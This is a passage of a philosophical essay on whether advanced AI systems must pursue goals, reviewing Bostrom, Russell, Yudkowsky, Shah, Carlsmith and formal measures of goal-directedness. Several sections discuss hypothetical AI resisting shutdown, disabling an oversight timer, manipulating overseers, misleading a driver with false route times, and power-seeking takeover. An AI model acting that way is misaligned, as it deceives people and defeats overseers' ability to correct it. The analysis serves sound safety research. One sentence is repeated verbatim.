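Bostrom doesn't give a reason to think that a superintelligence must have final goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of this skill could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph on which each point is a possible agent with some level of intelligence and some motivation. A system that uses its planning skill only to answer other people's questions, with no final goal of its own,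 has no obvious place on this graph. When predicting what a superintelligence would want, he suggests that its designers might succeed in giving it a goal, or that a digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. These are ways a system could come to have goals, so his conclusion is conditional on the system having them.

In a footnote, Bostrom also moves from having a goal to maximizing the probability of achieving it. His example is an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. He supposes that it maximizes expected utility, though the phrase is easy to miss, and points out that after making the paperclips it could keep acquiring resources to check that there really are 32. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check halves it. After ten checks the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and a maximizer with no better use for its resources would run an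 eleventh. An agent that wanted 32 paperclips but was satisfied once it was 99.9% sure would stop after four. Both agents pursue the same outcome, so the claim that an advanced system would be a maximizer needs a separate argument.

Stuart Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig defines an agent by its sensors and actuators, but his *Human Compatible* (2019) uses a stronger notion, in which machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. One of his arguments about shutdown, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", concerns a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026), a paper about why an AI might undermine human control, quotes this line and a chess passage from a recent edition of the textbook. In that passage, a machine might blackmail its opponent or take over extra computing power as "a logical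 consequence of defining winning as the sole objective". Chess engines have had winning as their sole objective for decades, and none has blackmailed an opponent. This doesn't refute Russell and Norvig, because they are imagining a machine that can reason and act beyond the chessboard, but it shows that the behaviour doesn't follow from the objective alone.

Russell thinks that AI researchers usually build systems with a fixed objective, and he wants them to stop. He doesn't claim that every intelligent system must have one. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Suppose such a robot thinks that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan regardless has an expected value of 2. If the owner knows which case it is and will switch the robot off when the plan is bad,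 leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 6, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. Yet it pursues an outcome and chooses actions by their predicted results, just as the coffee robot does. The argument that a machine will resist shutdown therefore also depends on the machine being sure of its objective, or at least not expecting people to correct it.

### From consistent choices to a full cauldron

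Yudkowsky (2016), in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University, also begins by assuming goals, and asks which ones we should give to sufficiently advanced machines. According to *AI Alignment*, the abridged transcript published by his own organization, MIRI, he opened by describing systems that make good decisions "in the service of whatever goals they may have been programmed with".

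He then gives an early version of the argument from his essay on coherence. His first example is someone who takes a lot of Uber rides because their preferences among three cities are circular. He says that anyone who avoids such waste behaves as if they had a utility function, and that this justifies using utility functions to talk about advanced future agents. In the next part of the talk, a robot has to fill a cauldron. He says this "obviously" corresponds to giving the robot a utility function that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

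In the argument about Uber rides, the utility function was an observer's summary of consistent choices, and it could have scored anything. In the cauldron example, a designer puts the utility function into the robot, and it scores one fact about the world, whether the cauldron is full. The robot keeps pouring water because it can always make a full cauldron slightly more likely, and for the same reason it builds other robots to carry on if someone suspends it. Suppose a second robot has a utility function that gives 1 to pouring one bucket and then standing still, and 0 to every other sequence of actions. Its preferences are just as consistent, so nobody can get it to pay for rides in circles, but it won't flood the workshop. We therefore can't infer from consistency alone which of these robots to expect.

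Yudkowsky doesn't commit the fallacy in the talk as a whole, because he assumes from the start that the systems have goals. But the earlier part is headed "Coherent decisions imply a utility function", and a listener could easily think the cauldron function is the one coherence implies.

But the earlier part is headed "Coherent decisions imply a utility function", so a listener could easily think the cauldron function is the one that coherence implies.

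People disagreed about this after Shah published his essay. One reviewer accepted his proof but thought Yudkowsky meant only to describe how an agent that is already goal-directed must choose. Shah answered that the talk and Yudkowsky's essay on coherence seem to make a stronger claim. He added that it doesn't really matter whether the stronger claim is there, because readers come away believing it, and that he would have found the correction extremely useful himself two years earlier. Shah's reply is a fair comment on how people learned the argument, but it doesn't settle what Yudkowsky meant.

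A later defence is that training a system on future outcomes would remove any preference for going in circles, much as natural selection does in animals. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it supplies a step earlier presentations tended to leave out. The full argument has to show that the system cares about outcomes, and then that competently pursuing outcomes leads to instrumental drives. Coherence helps show the second, and training might establish the first, but only if it produces systems that care about outcomes.

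### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized Yudkowsky's organization for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He used "agent" to mean a system that carries out the action it scores highest. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to drive it. Karnofsky acknowledged that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as one could to any set of actions, but he denied that it was trying to maximize anything. So he had set aside the utility-representation reading six years before Shah's essay.

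Yudkowsky replied that the system Karnofsky wanted was a "planning Oracle", which searches for plans and reports them. He argued that making one safe would require much of the same expertise as making an agent safe, because it would still have to select plans by their consequences and decide how to present them, and people might be unable to check a complicated plan by reading it. This argument doesn't require Google Maps to have hidden goals. He and Karnofsky disagreed partly about whether the property that matters is searching for plans or acting to bring about their results.

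Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes and the coast road takes 30, and a driver will choose the coast road unless it takes more than 40. One program scores the routes and displays their true times, so the driver takes the coast road. A second program scores the displays it could show by how early the driver would arrive. It falsely shows 45 minutes for the coast road, so the driver takes the main road and arrives ten minutes sooner. Both programs plan and maximize something, but only the second chooses what to display based on how it will affect the driver's choice.

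Karnofsky was right that programs of the first kind exist and are useful, but Yudkowsky's worry about plans still applies to much more powerful versions of them. People who follow a plan they can't understand become an extension of the program that produced it, and a bad plan could do great harm even if the program has no goal of getting them to follow it. This is a reason to be careful with planning tools, but not to expect them to resist shutdown.

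The LessWrong wiki entry on agents came to include two definitions through a series of edits. In the earliest version, which Alex_Altair created, an agent has preferences and takes the action that maximizes them. An edit then replaced "preferences" with "a utility function". A later edit applied this description to a "rational agent" and added Russell and Norvig's sensors-and-actuators definition as the more general one.

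The entry's account of Yudkowsky changed too. An early version cited his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* for the argument that all intelligences "have goals" because they select correct beliefs from a much larger space of incorrect ones. A later version also cited his reply to Karnofsky and changed the conclusion to say that they are "necessarily agents". This is trivially true on the textbook definition, without the point about beliefs, but it doesn't follow on the utility-based definition. For example, a weather program selects an accurate forecast from a vast number of inaccurate ones without evaluating what will happen after it issues the forecast.

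Yudkowsky's own argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* is less abrupt. He considers someone who checks a watch and tells another person the time. This doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but the person implicitly wanted to answer the question, and used a brain and a watch well suited to answering it. So the entry is right that he attributes goals to systems that answer questions. But wanting to give a correct answer is a limited goal. Someone with that goal might or might not get a better watch, depending on how much they care about accuracy and what else they could do with the time. His reply to Karnofsky is mainly about how hard it would be to make a planning system safe, and that argument doesn't depend on every intelligence being an agent.

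### A definition with premises added

*The Veto Variable* is a useful test because it starts with a very weak definition. Clark calls a system goal-directed if its behaviour "is well-approximated by the maximization (or near-maximization) of some objective function". If the function may score histories, every system qualifies, including all 81 vacuum tables. Clark recognizes that the definition doesn't identify which function is the system's own, but says the argument doesn't need this because further premises restrict the cases it covers.

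Those premises considerably limit where the conclusion applies. The agent's preferences must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which excludes agents with preferential gaps of the kind Thornley proposes. Its goal must take time to achieve and require the agent to keep running with the same objective until then. This excludes goals that the agent could delegate, or achieve by starting a process that no longer needs it. People must be able to intervene. The agent must also be "settled", meaning that it doesn't expect an intervention to teach it anything about its goal or correct any of its mistakes.

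If $X^*$ is how much of the goal the agent expects to achieve when nobody intervenes, $v$ is the probability that someone does, and $L$ is the average loss when that happens, it can expect to achieve

$$X^* - vL.$$

A parcel robot would sort 100 parcels in a full shift. If it has a 10% chance of losing half the shift to an intervention, the expected number falls to 95. Halving that chance raises it to 97.5. Clark concludes that making people less willing to intervene would help with any goal of this kind, and calls the claim, with all its conditions attached, "nearly analytic".

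The same arithmetic applies to a conveyor belt that sorts parcels by a fixed mechanism. More parcels get sorted if people are less likely to stop the belt, but the belt will never do anything to influence them. Clark's prediction about behaviour depends on the agent being able to reason about its own goals, notice that people might override them, and compare the drawbacks of different responses. Those abilities belong to the goal-pursuit reading, and they come from the requirement that the agent be "sufficiently capable", not from the definition of goal-directedness.

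The definition could instead require near-maximization in every situation, including those where the system could influence the people in charge. The conveyor belt would then fail it, but an AI system's ordinary behaviour wouldn't be enough to show that the system meets it. Clark accepts that whether current frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost is an open question. The paper's argument is therefore conditional rather than equivocal, though someone who read only the definition could think the argument covered far more systems than it does.

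Clark also argues that even a benevolent goal can give an agent a reason to weaken human control. If an AI's goal is the total welfare of everyone, killing everyone would defeat it, but manipulating the few people who can override the AI might not. With 1,000 overseers in a population of 10 million, and equal welfare for each person, eliminating all of the overseers' welfare would reduce the total by only 0.01%. This calculation assumes that nobody else is worse off when oversight fails, and that the goal simply adds up welfare. Clark notes that the argument fails if the goal treats people's autonomy as something the AI must never violate. So even if an agent pursues outcomes, whether it has a reason to weaken human control depends heavily on which outcomes it pursues.

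### Goals as an explicit premise

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes goal pursuit a premise that readers can reject. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also engage in agentic planning, meaning they use models of the world to "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", and their models represent with reasonable accuracy what they could gain from having power over people.

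A calculator fails this test, and so does Google Maps, which makes plans but doesn't execute them. Carlsmith's first premise is that it will become possible and financially feasible to build systems that pass, and his second is that there will be strong incentives to do so. He doesn't claim that every advanced AI system will pass. His third premise is that it will be much harder to build systems that pass without seeking power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek power in those ways but still look attractive to deploy. His remaining premises are that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

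Carlsmith warns that "muddyness about abstractions" such as agency is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. In later work he wrote that we will be able to predict certain advanced systems well by treating them as though they were pursuing goals. This resembles Omohundro's "as if", but Carlsmith's claim can be false, because a prediction about what a system will do next can fail.

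Making goal pursuit a premise also lets readers see how much the risk estimate depends on it. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated an 80% chance of strong incentives to build such systems, given that they are feasible, and about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 overall. He later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Someone who thought the incentives were half as likely, but agreed with his other original estimates, would get about 2.5%. Omohundro's definition doesn't allow this adjustment, because a system without goals isn't an AI in his sense.

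## Definitions of goal-directedness that exclude some programs

Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems that plan in pursuit of objectives. To check its premises, we need to identify those systems, which we can't do with a definition that every program satisfies. For a risk argument, the definition must exclude some programs, and the property it picks out must also make instrumental drives likely. Most proposals meet the first requirement better than the second.

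### When it helps to assume a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we decide whether a system has goals by looking at how best to predict it. In what he called the physical stance, we predict it from its construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and he held that we are justified in saying it has goals if this helps us predict it.

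*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three of Daniel Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already predict the whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can pick moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

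Dennett's test excludes the stone, but it doesn't show how much to rely on attributing a goal to something when doing so has predicted its behavior correctly so far. Saying that a thermostat "wants the room at 20 degrees" is a good way to predict when it will turn on the heating. But it also suggests, wrongly, that the thermostat would try to stop an electrician from unscrewing it from the wall.

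In his reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez similarly asks whether a utility maximizer is the best model of the system. "Best" can mean quickest to use. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. "Best" can also mean shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility, and it is shorter. So the twitching robot isn't goal-directed in this sense.

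The length of a program depends on the programming language, but Fernandez points out that the lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount. This amount is less of a concern for complicated systems, but for a thermostat it could easily be larger than the difference between the two descriptions.

Fernandez then argues that if we know a system's utility function better than we know its behaviour, we can often predict what it will do by imagining what we would do with the same goal. For most goals, we would want more computing power and would try not to be switched off, so he expects such systems to do the same, an inference that risk arguments need.

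Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people, including some of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and their laptops aren't going to take over the world. He distinguished two reasons why we might explain a system's behaviour by a goal. Doing so might let us predict its behaviour in new situations very accurately, which tells us something about the system. Or we might know so little about the system that a goal is our best guess, in which case we should be much less sure what it will do in an extreme situation.

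The shortest-program version avoids the laptop problem, because the length of a program doesn't depend on what Shah's relatives know. But it is hard to use. Another commenter pointed out that to tell whether a utility maximizer is the best model of a proposed AI, we would have to work out how the AI behaves in many situations, and by then we could check whether it deceives us in any of them. Another reply noted that the definition should count a mouse as goal-directed without implying that mice are dangerous. On that view, the danger depends on how powerful an optimizer the best model is.

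### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. An observer considers two explanations of a system. If it is a device, some rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually, though not always, takes the best action for reaching it. The observer gives each explanation a probability of 1/2 and then watches. After inputs $x$ and actions $y$,

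$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, gave to those actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, it chooses its direction from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. As an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. Converted into odds, some of their results are:

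| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | Over 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

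The three-line vacuum program would probably be classified as a device, because its three lines predict every move it makes. Describing it as an agent that prefers clean squares doesn't predict its moves once the floor is clean, since that preference then gives it no reason to choose one action over another.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the probabilities the observer starts with. If the device explanations include every possible computer program, with shorter programs more probable, some of those programs compute what an agent would do. The agent explanation can then never be more than a fixed factor more probable than the device explanation. If the observer instead penalizes programs for long running times but doesn't count the time an agent would spend planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on complicated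 goals to fix this. That seems reasonable, but it is still the observer's choice, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

Passing this test doesn't make instrumental drives likely. The AlphaGo network is easiest to explain by the goal of winning, but it can only choose points on a Go board. It has no way to acquire computers, and its games don't test whether it would if it could.

### Would it adapt?

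*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two objections to comparing explanations in this way. If a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. The method also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so someone applying it can mistake an accident for a purpose. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water completely, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

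They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. To illustrate this, they imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

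$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four. Choosing left then gets the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that finds out about the ice and switches to left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does equally well on the original floor, but it fails.

An installed thermostat fails too. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder.

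However, if the designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent if we include the process that created it. Similarly, training in a different environment would produce a different reinforcement learning policy, so they count the training process as an agent. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it no longer changes.

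This depends on what we count as a single decision. In the second section's example, someone swapped the motor wires of the vacuum cleaners. One program kept trying to go right, while another tried left after a few failures. The second program's agent function didn't change, because it already covered percept sequences that end in failed moves. If we treat each move as a separate decision, the program changes how it chooses after the failures, so it passes the test. If we treat the whole run as one decision, its way of choosing stays the same, so it fails. The same question arises for an AI model with fixed weights that corrects its course halfway through a task.

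A system that adapts meets one condition for the instrumental drives, since its choices depend on their results. But the test doesn't show how the system finds out about those results. The mouse could learn about the ice by slipping on it. The parcel robot can't learn about the timer by letting it end the shift, because the robot would be off before it could use the lesson. To disable the timer on its first shift, it would have to predict what the timer does. A training process that compared many shifts could reveal the timer's effect by trial and error, and would favour robots that happened to disable the timer.

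### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a computable measure that comes in degrees. They also objected that the adaptation test requires someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". Without those labels, the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* no longer finds an agent in the same causal model.

They return to Dennett's idea and ask how well a particular utility function predicts a system's behaviour. For every level of performance, from the worst possible to the best, they take the most random policy that performs at that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and subtract what a uniformly random guess would have scored. In a Markov decision process, the result is

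$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t\left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{k_t}\right)\right].$$

In maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the system follows policy $\pi$ and takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, where it has $k_t$ options. The parameter $\beta$ determines how well the predicting policy $\pi_\beta$ scores on the utility function $U$. The predicting policy chooses at random when $\beta=0$, is nearly optimal when $\beta$ is large and positive, and is nearly the worst possible when $\beta$ is large and negative.

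Consider a mouse that can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes to it 90% of the time. With two options, the predicting policies go to the cheese with some probability between 0 and 1, and the best predictor is the one that does so with probability 0.9. The score is

$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1-\ln\tfrac12=\ln 2-0.325=0.368 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues work out the case of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, which scores 0.19.

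The paper describes the score as the evidence that the system is pursuing or avoiding something rather than acting at random. At 0.368 nats per choice, 20 typical choices favour the explanation that the mouse is pursuing the cheese over random choice by about 1,600 to 1. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.368, because random choice is equally unlikely to produce that behaviour. The paper mentions that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

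The score doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Suppose we test the vacuum programs against the number of clean squares, starting on square A with both squares dirty. The cleaner's first three actions are suck, right, suck. A maximizer of clean squares would do the same, so each action adds $\ln 3$ to the score. After that the floor is clean and every action is equally good, so the cleaner's total is only 3.3 nats. The dirt-avoider never sucks. A policy that minimizes clean squares correctly rules out sucking, one of the three options, at all 1,000 steps, so the dirt-avoider's total is $1{,}000\ln(3/2)$, or about 405 nats. It scores higher because it had many more chances to show that its behaviour was related to dirt.

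The search for a best-fitting utility function can also find a different goal from the one the designer intended. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a goal region in one corner. When they extended the goal region from one square to four along each edge, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger region is easier to reach. But when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the true reward did.

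### How the score becomes trivial again

The measure excludes programs only if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese. If the utility function may depend on the mouse's own movements, one that gives a point for going left predicts the mouse's behavior perfectly, and the mouse scores 0.693.

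If we allow any utility function over histories, we can use Shah's construction, which gives a point for whatever the policy does. A maximizer of that function predicts each action of a deterministic policy with certainty, so the policy gets the highest possible score. All 81 vacuum tables score $1{,}000\ln 3$, or about 1,099 nats, over 1,000 steps, so the cleaner and the dirt-avoider are equal, as they were in the second section.

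The same thing happens if the policy involves chance. Let the utility of an action be the logarithm of the probability that the policy takes it:

$$U(h,a)=\ln \pi(a\mid h).$$

With $\beta=1$, the predicting policy is then identical to $\pi$, and no other policy can predict $\pi$ better. The score depends only on how far the system's behaviour is from uniform randomness. Two robots that pursue nothing can therefore get very different scores. One that rolls a die to choose each twitch scores 0, while one that follows a list of twitches rolled in advance gets the maximum.

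MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the user choose target variables that leave out the system's own actions. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. The user would also have to leave out indirect records of the system's actions, such as the log file in the second section.

One of their theorems concerns instrumental goals. If a system's actions affect a target only through some set of intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. For example, the parcel robot's actions in the first half of its shift affect the final count only through the state of the warehouse and the robot at half-time, so they are at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the final count.

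We can't tell from this which state the robot will aim for. It might have a second arm by half-time, or it might have started an identical replacement and let its own power run out. To conclude from the theorem that the robot will preserve itself or acquire resources, we still need to know its goal and what it would give up by taking each option.

The score also applies only to situations like those in which it was measured. If no timer appears in the tests, a robot that would disable one gets the same score as a robot that would leave it alone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the system after deliberate changes to its environment, which would combine their measure with the adaptation test, but they leave this to future work.

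### Planning, scale and coherence

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set a much higher standard in 2020. Kenton and colleagues list his six criteria, which we can gloss roughly as follows:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the outcomes they would produce.
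- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- Coherence: its parts work together on the plan it has judged best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A system can meet each of these criteria to different degrees. A thermostat meets none of them to any interesting extent. The AlphaGo network without search doesn't plan, so it meets the criteria poorly even though a goal is the shortest explanation of its moves. A route planner considers many sequences of turns and compares them by arrival time, but it needn't represent itself or take into account what happens after the trip.

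Ngo's criteria fit the derivation of instrumental drives much better than the other definitions. Scale, self-awareness, planning and consequentialism cover most of the five premises behind the parcel robot's drives. Coherence helps because a system whose parts work against each other may fail to carry out a plan to protect itself, and flexibility helps a system find another plan if the first fails. But Gallow's milk-delivering AI could meet all six criteria and still not waste time collecting resources, because its goal is urgent.

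These criteria fit better but are harder to check, because they concern how a system makes its choices. Kenton and colleagues note that each also leaves room for interpretation. For example, it is unclear how many plans a system must consider, and over how many years. Observing a system's behaviour helps, but a large enough lookup table could imitate a planner on any finite set of tests. Researchers could instead look for planning inside a neural network. MacDermott and colleagues think this approach could have advantages, though in 2024 they described the field as still in its infancy.

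### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching a system or by looking inside it. They hold that a score describes how well somebody's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself, and that interpretations that predict the system equally well are all valid.

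They begin with some awkward cases for the MEG score. If a maze has no cheese in it, we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. The MEG score for cheese in such a maze is 0, which is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so they say that all mice are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This seems harmless if the score measures evidence, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goals.

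A more serious problem is how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in the cheese, cheese now but not tomorrow, or to eat before another mouse does. These descriptions can all fit the same trips through the maze, and someone can always add another detail. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone could specify goals precisely enough outside toy examples.

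They also object that the usual causal models describe one agent in a world that doesn't react strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a good reason not to expect an exact score for an AI that negotiates with people. It doesn't show that the AI has no goals, and they acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

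To test whether goals can be identified by looking inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no distinctive signature in the weights, because many different settings of the weights can perform the same task. They acknowledge that they may have used the wrong kind of program. The networks also did nothing but sort data points into classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that plan.

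The best reply to their general argument is that a measure can depend on a chosen goal and still be informative. They mention a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Suppose a real mouse goes to yellow cheese 90% of the time. The goals "cheese" and "yellow things" both score 0.368, so these trips don't show which of the two the mouse has.

Now suppose we add an equal number of trips with white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other, and the mouse still goes to the cheese 90% of the time. Over all the trips, it reaches cheese 90% of the time and something yellow only half the time. The score for cheese is still 0.368, but the score for yellow things drops to 0. Anyone who uses the same trips and candidates will get these scores, whatever they believe about the minds of mice. The scores would also help them predict how the mouse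 will respond to a yellow brick.

Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this reply. They are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. They prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations and observe their behavior, which could reveal persistence or sensitivity to rules without anyone having to name a goal.

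Their criticism is a reason not to call a system "0.4 goal-directed" without naming the goal and the situations. It also means that a low score can't prove a system is safe, since its real goal might not be among the candidates. But a risk argument doesn't usually need a complete list of an AI's goals, because it makes claims about a few particular outcomes, such as whether the system stays on. Researchers can name those outcomes in advance and test for them. The tests would have to include situations in which staying on conflicts with the system's assigned task, because otherwise the two candidate goals would be as hard to tell apart as cheese and yellow things.

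### The state of the definitions in 2026

Researchers still hadn't settled on a definition by September 2026. Levine describes a scale that runs from a thermostat through a chess engine to a person who chooses and revises goals over decades, and asks what increases along it. Until that question is answered, researchers can measure the longest tasks an AI system can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. This shows how much a system can get done, but not what its goals are.

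Levine offers two mathematical starting points. One is the utility maximizer. The other comes from neuroscience and treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make its predictions true. Its goal is a probability distribution $g$ over observations, and it tries to avoid observations that $g$ makes surprising. For example, a creature that strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37 degrees puts on a coat when it is cold. We can translate such a goal into a utility function:

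$$u=\sum_t \ln g(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$. The difference is that the predictor also values information directly, whereas a utility maximizer seeks information only when it helps with something else. So the second definition includes a drive to gather information from the start, instead of deriving it from the agent's other goals.

Researchers have made more progress in understanding agents' knowledge than their goals. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about systems that keep making nearly the best choice when they are told how their environment has changed. If we know such a system's goal, we can almost always recover an approximate causal model of the relevant part of its environment from its choices. The original theorem covers only decisions that don't alter the environment the system is reasoning about, so it doesn't apply to a robot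 that can disable a timer. A later result covers systems that can achieve a wide range of goals in several steps.

To see how this works, suppose a system chooses between two treatments and wants to cure the patient. Treatment A can work only if the patient has a certain gene, and treatment B only if the patient doesn't. We vary the probability $\alpha$ that the patient has the gene, tell the system what it is, and see when the system changes its choice. If $a$ and $b$ are its estimates of how often each treatment works in the right patient, it switches when

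$$\alpha a=(1-\alpha)b.$$

If it switches at $\alpha=1/3$, then $a=2b$, so it must think that A is twice as effective as B.

This inference works because we knew that the system valued all cures equally. A system that thought the treatments were equally effective but valued a cure by A twice as much as any other cure would switch at the same point. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, even in principle. Knowing how developers trained a system could provide those assumptions, for example.

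## Whether training and demand produce goal-directed systems

We can test an existing system for goal-directedness, but warnings about advanced AI are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, so they need a reason to expect those systems to pursue outcomes. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* does not rule out such a reason. Shah rejected only the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone, and set aside the separate claim that people are particularly likely to build systems with goals.

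People have tried to supply the missing premise by appealing to the pressure on inconsistent systems to become consistent, how training works, what developers and their customers want, and what difficult tasks require. None of these arguments is a proof. Some describe a tendency that other influences could outweigh, and others are forecasts about what people will do.

### Pressure towards coherence

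Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that although Shah's construction shows that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She added that whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not just on whether an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent.

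Her example is a bot that buys a gym membership for its user. It accepts a basic membership at $5 a week, then an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user then pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could still call the bot coherent, since it might simply prefer agreeing to things. But suppose it is actually driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs the two differently each time. It then treats morning classes as worth at least $2 a week when it upgrades but at most $1 when it takes the discount.

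If the bot can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to settle on one figure. At $1.50 it would turn down the upgrade, and at $3 it would keep the classes and turn down the discount. Either figure would change its behaviour, although an observer could have called the old behaviour coherent too. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the driveway, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple has a reason to change something, and they will probably drive off eventually.

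The bot's makers could also remove the inconsistency, or more consistent bots could drive the bot out of the market. Grace focuses on self-correction and expects the other two processes to work similarly.

None of this would matter for AI risk if a system were as likely to end up twitching consistently as pursuing outcomes consistently. Grace guesses that becoming consistent usually leaves a system close to where it started. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure like twelve, rather than develop an unrelated desire such as riding a dolphin. It will also push harder in roughly the same direction as before because it wastes less effort, much as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who take turns and undo each other's plans.

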